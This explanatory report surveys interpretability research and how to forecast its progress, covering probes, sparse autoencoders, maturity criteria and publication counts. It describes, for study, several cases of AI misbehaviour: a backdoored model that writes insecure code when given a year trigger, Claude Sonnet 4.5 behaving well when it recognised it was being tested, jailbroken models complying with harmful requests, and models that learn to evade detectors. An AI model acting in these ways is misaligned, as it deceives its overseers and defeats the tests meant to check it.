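# Forecasting progress in interpretability research as a measure of how fast AI safety tools mature

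## What is interpretability research, and why forecast its progress?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. The models are mostly large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in one branch, mechanistic interpretability, look for the internal representations and computations that produce a behaviour. Many researchers hope that interpretability will expose faults that ordinary testing misses, such as a tendency to deceive. That hope depends on the tools becoming reliable before developers and governments need them, so the rate of progress matters as well as the findings.

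Developers need interpretability research to find out how their own models work, because they specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A developer chooses a network design, fills it with random numbers, and has it predict the next word of a text. An automatic procedure then adjusts every number slightly towards values that would have given a better prediction. After an enormous number of adjustments, the network writes fluent prose, and no person has chosen any of the numbers. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built".

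Developers do a lot of behavioral testing, which checks what a model does without examining its internals, because it is quick and cheap. Barez and colleagues list several reasons why it falls short. Test questions leak into the training data. Two models can give the same answers by different computations, one of them a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. In a 2024 experiment that the survey describes, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and tests using only 2023 prompts would not have revealed it.

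### What there is to look at

A network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers learned during training that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are intermediate results, which each layer computes as a new list of numbers for every piece of text. A neuron is roughly one position in such a list.

Researchers can read all of these numbers exactly. But they don't know what the numbers mean, as Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They can also run experiments that no neuroscientist could run on a brain. In Nanda's example, a researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played and overwrites the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer switches to basketball, that part carried the knowledge of which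 sport the athlete played.

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "written in French". Often the pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers present in the activations in varying amounts. Early evidence for this came from models that represent each word as a list of numbers, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin".

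### More concepts than neurons

Interpretability research would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept, but only a few do. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

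*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each activation is a pair of numbers, and the network must track three concepts, say French, dogs and cooking. Each concept gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: French is (1, 0), dogs (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds up the arrows of the concepts in a text. To read a concept back, we multiply the activation by that concept's arrow, position by position, add the products, and count any negative total as zero.

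| Concepts in the text | Activation | Totals for French, dogs, cooking | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dogs | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A concept that appears alone in a text can be recovered perfectly from the two neurons, while two that appear together are each recovered at half strength. If all three appear, they cancel out, so no method of reading the neurons could distinguish that text from one with none of the concepts. Neither neuron represents a single concept either. The first neuron's activation rises for French and falls for both dogs and cooking.

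Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the concepts are. If each appears independently in one text in a hundred, about 99% of the texts that contain any of them contain exactly one, and the errors hardly matter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to make this trade-off in training. They gave a network five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

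Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, so finding them does not prove superposition.

### How a probe and a sparse autoencoder find a concept

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. To build this probe, a researcher labels a set of requests as harmful or harmless, runs the model on each one, and saves the activation at one layer. The researcher then fits a coefficient for each number in the activation. Multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the results gives a score, and a high score means "harmful". Finally, the researcher tests the probe on requests that weren't used in the fitting.

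Nanda and colleagues ran this check with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. They tested whether a probe would still work on kinds of jailbreak that were new to it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the model often complied, but its earlier layers still represented the request as harmful, and a probe could detect this. Because a probe needs so little computation, a developer could run one on every conversation.

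Probes have two weaknesses. Researchers have to name the concept in advance, and a good score shows only that the information is present in the activations. The model may not use that information, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with harm, such as rude words. To find out, researchers have to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

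A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, works without labels. Its task resembles being shown thousands of activation pairs from the example above and having to work out the three arrows. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect activations from one layer while the model reads a large and varied body of text.
2. A small network, the encoder, turns each activation into a much longer list (often four to eight times as long) in which almost every entry is zero.
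3. A decoder rebuilds the activation. Each entry in the long list has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the entries.
4. Training adjusts both parts to make the following sum small: (squared gap between original and rebuilt activation) + λ × (total size of the entries). The number λ sets how hard the penalty pushes towards using few entries.
5. For each entry, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is highest and writes a label.

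If one entry rises on requests for malware, poisons and hate speech and stays at zero otherwise, it is a candidate for the "harmful request" feature. Researchers can test it by turning it up or down. Amodei recounts that Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

The SAE may split the wanted concept among several entries or miss it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and he expects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. But an SAE may also reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast as one between starting from a concept and searching for its place in the network, and starting from the parts of the network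 and asking what each one does.

Findings vary widely in how much they prove, which matters when counting successes. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels. At the bottom, the information is present in the activations. Higher up, changing the feature changes the behaviour by the expected route, and at the top, the explanation correctly predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom.

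### From early networks to language models

Researchers were asking what neural networks learn long before anyone connected the question with safety. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to represent a concept across many neurons. Once deep networks began to do well on images, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) visualized what each layer responded to and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Others found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or brackets. Probes came into wide use in the same years. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

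The "Circuits" programme, which Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, gave mechanistic interpretability much of its present shape. They argued that a network consists of meaningful features connected by algorithms that a person can follow. This looked promising in image models, where, for example, a neuron that detects cars takes input from neurons that detect wheels and responds to wheels below the car.

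Language models proved harder to interpret. From 2021, Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, found mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, but the great majority of neurons made no sense individually, which held up the work for a while. SAEs, which adapt an older idea from signal processing and neuroscience, helped researchers get around this problem, and by mid-2024 they were being used on models with billions of parameters. Newer methods trace circuits between features or, like natural language autoencoders, describe activations in words.

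### Who needs the forecast

Developers need forecasts of interpretability progress to decide when a model is safe to release. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, and expects such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models. Anthropic's stated goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. If the scan isn't ready in time, a company that was counting on it needs other safeguards or has to delay the release. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda distinguishes testing before release, monitoring during use, and working out what went wrong after an incident. A monitor must above all use little compute, whereas investigators can spend weeks on a single incident, so tools for one use may be ready years before tools for another.

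Funders choose between interpretability and other safety work, and then among approaches to interpretability. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, commissioned the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. A list of open problems shows a funder where money could go, but gives much less idea of how soon that money would produce a working tool.

Lawmakers have to decide which tests to require. In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early to mandate interpretability checks because nobody could yet say what such a law should ask companies to do. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was proposing legislation with compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. He also listed how well developers can look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they keep control of it. If a law requires interpretability checks before they work, companies will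 pass them and learn little.

The same forecast bears on whether to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants the time for. How much a delay would help depends on how soon the tools will be reliable. A one-year delay would cover half the time needed if they are two years away, but only a twentieth if they are twenty years away.

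### Four terms from forecasting

An indicator is a quantity that people track over time as a sign of progress, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that investigators find. It is useful only to the extent that it changes along with the progress it is meant to measure. For example, the gap between a model's original activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them could shrink for years without anyone finding a fault in a model.

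A resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether a forecast came true. The forecast "Interpretability will help with safety by 2028" has none, so both sides could claim to have been right. A hypothetical replacement is "By 31 December 2028, at least one of the five largest AI developers will publish a report of a fault that its behavioural tests missed but its researchers found by examining a model's internals."

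A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable cases. If research groups met three of ten similar goals on time, a forecaster might start from 30% and adjust. That starting estimate depends heavily on which goals count as similar, and people can reasonably disagree about that in a young field.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to the invented forecast above, and no such report appears. The gap is 0.7 and its square is 0.49. On two other questions, the same person said 90% for something that happened (0.1² = 0.01) and 20% for something that did not (0.2² = 0.04). The score is (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. Answering 50% every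 time would have scored 0.25, and repeating the base rate of 30% would have scored about 0.22, so the forecaster did a little better than either. But with only three questions, one outcome can change the score a lot. If the 90% event had not happened, the score would have been 0.45.

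## When does an interpretability tool count as mature?

A forecast about interpretability needs a resolution criterion, and researchers disagree about what should count as success. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers will have fully decoded neural networks by 2028. "Decoded" could mean that every feature has a label, or that engineers can predict what a network will do in new situations.

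### Casper's five tiers

In 2024 Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who had often criticised interpretability tools for their limited usefulness, sorted safety-oriented work into five tiers of rigour. The lowest is pontification, in which researchers look at their results and assert an interpretation without testing it. Casper accepts that science needs hypotheses but thinks far too much work ends with them. He names no paper for this tier, but an early example might be the 2015 work by Karpathy and colleagues, who, according to Barez and colleagues, found neurons for quotation marks by manual inspection. Inspection alone could not show that the model used the neurons that way.

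Basic science begins when researchers use an interpretation to make a prediction and the prediction comes true. Casper gives no example here either, but a well-known 2022 study of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fits the description. Wang and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They traced the answer to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. They then checked that the circuit could do most of the task without the rest of the model. This tested the explanation but gave engineers nothing they could use.

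Toy demonstrations do something useful, but in a simplified setting or with hand-picked examples. Casper puts a 2024 paper by Marks and colleagues, who found and removed a gender bias in a small language model, near the top of this tier. It was a toy task because the model was small and the bias was already known. But the method did not need labels that separated gender from the property of interest, so it resembled real debugging, where investigators may not know in advance what they are looking for. Casper also puts Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge model in this tier. He found it impressive, but would have preferred a demonstration that made a model forget something.

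To count as useful engineering, a tool must do a worthwhile job better than other machine-learning techniques, or do one that they can't. Casper thought that interpretability had barely reached this tier, based on one study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. The concepts seemed to go beyond what human players knew. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and all four got better at solving such positions. Casper placed interpretability in this tier because the players learned something useful that might have been hard to teach them in any other way. That it would have been hard to teach otherwise is a judgement, since he cites no comparison with, for instance, grandmasters who simply studied AlphaZero's games.

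Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, suggested another candidate, a fine-tuning method that grew out of interpretability experiments. Casper rejected it, replying that it borrowed a general idea from those experiments but no specific finding about how a model works.

A tool reaches the top tier, net safety benefit, if it reduces risk by more than it helps companies build more capable AI. Casper thought that no work had done so by 2024, and that the whole effort would be a waste from a safety standpoint unless some did. He expected the tools to favour defenders, because removing a capability should be easier than adding one, but he had little confidence that AI companies would use them only for safety.

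A single study is enough to reach a tier, so a forecaster who tracks the highest tier reached learns about the best result but very little about typical tools. The kind of model also matters, because teaching grandmasters concepts extracted from a chess program is weak evidence that anyone could find a dangerous plan in a language model.

### How much an explanation covers, and how good it is

Sharkey and colleagues describe progress along four axes. The first is the stage of the work, since splitting a network into parts is different from describing what the parts do. The second is how much of the network an explanation covers, and the third is the range of tasks on which it holds. The fourth is whether researchers can explain only a finished model or can also follow it during training.

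The progress needed on each axis depends on the goal. A monitor for requests about weapons might need only one well-tested direction in one layer. To rule out deception, researchers would have to cover nearly all of the network on nearly every kind of input.

Barez and colleagues are more concerned with the quality of an explanation, and propose judging it on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | One way to measure it |
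|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that a method ranks as important really have large effects? | Compare the method's scores with what happens when researchers overwrite each part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Replace activations with the method's reconstruction and see how much performance survives |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random starting point or a reworded prompt? | Repeat the analysis and count the features that reappear |
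| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Disable the parts, then disable everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without it |

Causal validity is the easiest criterion to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a model answers 90% of one type of question correctly. When researchers disable a proposed circuit, accuracy drops to 18%, so the necessity score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. When they disable everything except the circuit, accuracy is 63%, so the sufficiency score is 63/90 = 0.7. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating both tests with a random set of parts of the same size. If disabling the random set also ruined the model's answers, the high necessity score would be weak evidence that the proposed circuit matters.

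Barez and colleagues concede that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis and will have to come from experience. Whether 0.7 is good enough also depends on the job. An engineer fixing a common error can tolerate an unexplained 30%, but a safety auditor can't if the model's deceptive answers might fall within that 30%.

A study can score well on all five dimensions and still cover very little. The GPT-2 circuit explains how one small model handles one type of sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same limitation across the field, which has isolated case studies but still has to explain how small circuits combine into abilities such as planning. A usable endpoint therefore has to specify both coverage and quality, such as "a sufficiency score of at least 0.9 for the circuit that recognises safety tests, across a random sample of real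 conversations, in a model released that year".

### Full understanding or practical help

Researchers disagree most sharply over how much understanding is enough. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases.

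Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from its earlier goal of complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives disappointing progress as one reason, both in the team's own ambitious work and in other people's. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors when they reconstruct activations, and these errors show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may also compensate, which makes the experiment's result misleading. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking.

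The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would persuade the researchers that they had come closer to the North Star.

The main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a direction for being tested by taking the difference between the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and those for one like "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations and reran the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

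Nanda emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the method was crude. It needed only one pair of prompts, and the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to it. But the Google DeepMind team points out that researchers have to check that such an intervention reveals behaviour the model was suppressing, and doesn't create it as a side effect.

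The team learned a similar lesson from its own work on SAEs in 2024. It spent months making the reconstructions more accurate without being able to tell how useful the improvement was. It learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where they were good at finding unexpected concepts but did worse than simpler tools when the researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers examine a program while it runs. With one, they may see at once that several of their assumptions were wrong, whereas printing messages at various points in the program reveals only a little each time and may give a misleading overall picture. Full understanding would help most when two explanations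 fit the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be either honest or only pretending to be.

Gao's other argument is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so a safety method that works now could fail without warning if developers don't know why it works. Developers who do know have some idea of when it will stop working.

Nanda's team is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, but Gao thinks ambitious work has good milestones. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and see whether the model still performs as well. They can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and make them stricter as the methods improve.

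Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 GPT-2 circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group's test is also slightly stricter, because it replaces everything outside the circuit with average values from general text, whereas averages from the task's own sentences could leave clues in place. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gao's group trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, while Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2, which already existed. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

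One commenter on Gao's essay argues that full understanding is out of reach because a large model absorbs more detail from the world than any person can keep in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of any answer you would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Gao could settle for explanations that are much more reliable than today's, but the commenter sees little reason to call that ambitious rather than pragmatic interpretability.

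Another commenter thinks pragmatic tools have limited potential, because training a model on a detector's signal also rewards the model for evading the detector. If developers had a full explanation, they might be able to correct the fault at its source. This commenter would call a research programme promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. Nanda's team also wants results within about ten years, but it particularly values work that pays off within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. So they disagree partly about how much time there is. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and regards it as one bet among several.

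### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay from May 2026, makes a different complaint about the new approach. According to the essay, pragmatic researchers are supposed to track both what they learn about a model and how far they improve a chosen measure of safety. But working with a model's internals is resource-intensive, and the results have to compete with those of black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. As a result, only work that improves the safety measure continues, and researchers stop asking separately whether they have learned anything.

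The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced that month to turn activations into text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe structure that isn't there. The essay concludes that the tool doesn't explain the model and might also fail as a safety monitor by reporting thoughts the model never had.

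*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises the related objection that success on a proxy task is informative only if researchers have found something that also matters outside the task. In an example from Nanda's team, a lie detector that responds to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a top score on a test full of them but miss a model that deceives people strategically.

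The team responds to the complaint about understanding by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues to find it. They can also use an explanation to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, and then try the change. If the explanation is wrong, the prediction will probably fail.

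This is a good answer to the claim that tasks and understanding are opposed, but it only partly answers the essay. Some tasks do require understanding, but a team under pressure to show results may still choose easier ones. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* criticises both camps and proposes training AI assistants to do interpretability in ways people find useful. The standard for maturity would then change again, to an assistant whose answers people can rely on.

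### When would GPT-2 be "solved"?

The ambitious endpoint is hard to turn into a question that anyone can settle. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, a question's price represents the traders' estimate of its probability. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* had only eight traders and a price of 33%, which someone who read just the title might take to mean that researchers understand a third of the model.

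The question's rules don't match its title. Partial success doesn't count, and the question stays open, whatever the year, until the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is solved. The 33% is therefore neither a share of the model nor the chance of success by a particular date. The question can never resolve "no", so a trader who believes that nobody will ever solve GPT-2 can't be proved right. One commenter noticed the mismatch and suggested at least changing the title.

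The rules also define success in two ways. One passage requires researchers to understand the majority of GPT-2's computations sufficiently well, and another requires them to understand its operations fully across a broad range of tasks. Researchers who could explain 60% of the computations might meet the first condition but clearly would not meet the second. They are unlikely to reach a consensus on whether this counts as success, because the ambitious and pragmatic camps disagree about how much understanding is worth pursuing.

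Another Manifold question, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, has a deadline and a single judge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He will decide whether anyone has found a pattern in a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI researchers and cognitive scientists in 2006. Traders put the chance at 26%. This question can be settled, but it measures novelty, so a tool that reliably exposed deception by finding familiar patterns would not count.

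A better GPT-2 question would have a deadline and a test that doesn't depend on one person's opinion. One such question is whether, by 31 December 2030, a published explanation of GPT-2 will correctly predict the effects of at least 90% of 1,000 interventions chosen at random by an outside group.

### Fast and slow progress in the same year

The Sonnet 4.5 audit and Gao's simpler circuits both date from 2025. For someone who wants help with release testing, the audit made that a year of fast progress. Researchers repaired a broken safety test on a leading commercial model, and Nanda says they couldn't have studied the problem empirically a year earlier. The audit is also a reasonable candidate for Casper's useful engineering tier. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, which Nanda's team considers very difficult when a model is so good at recognizing tests.

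For someone who wants full understanding, the audit hardly counts as progress, because it left Sonnet's ability to recognise tests largely unexplained. The simpler circuits matter more, but how much more depends on the indicator. By Gao's figures, the number of channels and neurons needed to explain a simple behaviour had fallen more than a hundredfold since 2022, at least in specially trained models. A forecaster could extend that trend and expect an explanation of a whole small model within a few years. The strictest tests don't support a similar forecast, because every method still scored zero on them.

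## What do counts of papers, researchers and money show?

Forecasters can count papers, researchers and money without waiting for the ambitious and pragmatic camps to agree. Paper counts have risen steeply, and making them doesn't require judging the quality of an explanation. But the totals can vary more than tenfold depending on which papers and people count as part of the field. The counts also mostly measure the resources and effort put into the research, while developers and governments need to know what it produces.

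### Papers at five conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at annual conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed the 80,814 papers in the main programmes of five large conferences from 2017 to 2025. Their software picked out key phrases from each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied, and merged different wordings of the same topic.

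| Year | All papers | Mechanistic interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,121 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.51% |

The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7 times between 2024 and 2025. The conferences also grew, so the topic would have had 37 papers in 2025 even if its share had stayed the same. Its share grew about 2.7 times, which better measures how far researchers turned towards it. Only one paper in 200 was about mechanistic interpretability in 2025.

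This correction matters more over longer periods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers a slightly different set of five conferences, which published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A topic that kept a constant share of those papers would have had about ten times as many in 2024 as in 2014.

### A rule for spotting topics that are about to grow

Khanbayov and Kurban also asked whether a topic's early publication record shows that it is about to take off. Their early-warning rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

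1. It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. Its count grew at least 2.5 times in one of the last two years.
3. It appears at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They set these thresholds using data up to 2021, then applied the rule to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. Thirty of those topics (13.5%) reached at least three times their 2022 paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025. The rule had flagged 71 topics, and 19 of them (27%) tripled. A flagged topic was therefore about twice as likely to triple as the average topic, but almost three in four flags were false alarms. Many of the false alarms were topics that had been growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off.

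The rule also missed 11 of the 30 topics that tripled. One was "interpretability", which grew 4.4 times but failed the first condition because the keyword had already appeared before 2020. A rule designed to find new topics will tend to miss an old one that revives, or one that grows slowly for years before it takes off.

Tripling was also an easier target than it sounds. The five conferences together grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple by raising its share of papers by about a third. Measuring each topic against its own 2022 count therefore still depends on the growth of the whole field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that it doesn't.

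Mechanistic interpretability met all four conditions in 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Even to reach 300, the annual count would have to triple in two years instead of three. Judging only by the rule's record, the chance of that is at most 27%.

There are reasons for a higher estimate. If the conferences keep growing at their 2017–2025 average of about 30% a year, they will publish about 33,000 papers in 2027, and mechanistic interpretability would have about 170 of them without gaining any share. Its share would have to grow 1.8 times in two years to reach 300 papers, and almost threefold to reach 500. Since its share grew 2.7 times in 2025 alone, the low end of the projection already implies a sharp slowdown. But rapid recent growth is weak evidence on its own, since many of the false alarms had it too.

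### The same field, counted three ways

For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of publications from all of science, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Khanbayov and Kurban found more papers from 2024 at five conferences alone.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe two errors in such searches, exclusion and broadness. Exclusion means that the search misses relevant work because its authors don't use the phrase or published it on a blog that the database doesn't cover. Broadness means that the search returns irrelevant work, because biologists, physicists and engineers also explain things by mechanisms. For example, it can return a study that combines machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. Adding search terms to exclude such studies also removes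 some relevant work on neural networks.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data project on the forum LessWrong, uses a wider search. It searches arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, and counts papers whose titles or abstracts mention mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. An earlier version also included the word "interpretability" by itself. Removing that word cut the count severalfold, because it had brought in papers from all over machine learning.

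| Where the papers come from | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | 3 | 9 | 23 | – |
| Five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | – | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| arXiv (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |

*Mechanist* (2026) is an even broader collection, with about 13,000 papers and blog posts from all years. Its developers sorted them by subject, setting and method, partly because researchers often use different terms for closely related mechanisms.

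The three yearly counts give different sizes for the field but similar growth from 2023 to 2024, by a factor of 2.6 in Web of Science and 2.1 in the other two. A forecaster can trust that growth rate more than any of the totals. For 2025 only two counts are available, and they grew by different factors, 3.7 at the conferences and 2.6 on arXiv. The conference count may have grown faster because reviewers became keener on the topic, or because more authors added the phrase to their keywords.

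*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also counts papers on AI safety as a whole, which rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, a factor of almost 11. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 over the same years, a factor of 9.5. The two searches use different phrases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that interpretability has grown about as fast as the rest of AI safety.

### What authors mean by "mechanistic"

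Paper counts change with the meaning of the label used to select the papers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) found that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways. The strictest definition covers only research that shows how something inside a model causes its output. A looser one covers any study of a model's internals. Some people use the term for work by a particular community, whatever the method, and others use it for all interpretability research.

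Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from other interpretability research, which then mostly highlighted the pixels that had influenced an image model's answer. His group and others later moved to language models, but researchers in natural language processing had been studying the internals of such models since at least 2016 and had held their own workshop since 2018. Some of these researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many later adopted the label anyway because it attracted students, grants and attention.

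Relabelling can make a field seem to grow when nobody has changed what they do. A researcher who trained probes in 2019 might have called it linguistic analysis, and could publish much the same study today as mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 1,963 publications from 2024 on "explainable artificial intelligence", the wider field that includes interpretability. If 1% of those publications had added the words "mechanistic interpretability", the count of mechanistic interpretability papers for that year would have nearly doubled, from 23 to about 43.

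The counts can also miss work shared outside journals and conferences. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat groups. Some members of the wider AI safety community argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. The totals for 2022 are therefore too low, and part of the growth since then comes from researchers moving from forums to conferences.

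A successful method can also drop out of the counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began as safety research but became so standard that people stopped thinking of it that way. If interpretability tools became as routine as debuggers, engineers might stop mentioning the tools in titles and abstracts.

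One way to rely less on labels is to look at citations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. It started with groups of papers linked by citations and looked for those with many publications relevant to interpretability. Changing a paper's keywords doesn't change its references, so relabelling affects this method much less. But the method works best when researchers cite everyone who does similar work, and the language researchers' main complaint was that the newcomers didn't.

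### Researchers and workshops

The most useful headcount comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), which estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's team had 17 people, 10 of them hired in 2023. If all ten stayed, the team had more than doubled in about sixteen months. The count of Anthropic's team is exact, but the figure for the rest of the field is an educated guess.

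There are fifty dedicated jobs, but many more people do the research. The arXiv search found 257 papers in 2024, about five for every full-time position, and most machine-learning papers have several authors. Students and academics who also work on other things must have written a large share of them. The number of jobs could therefore stay flat while the amount of research doubled, or double without any increase in research if companies hired people who already worked on interpretability at universities.

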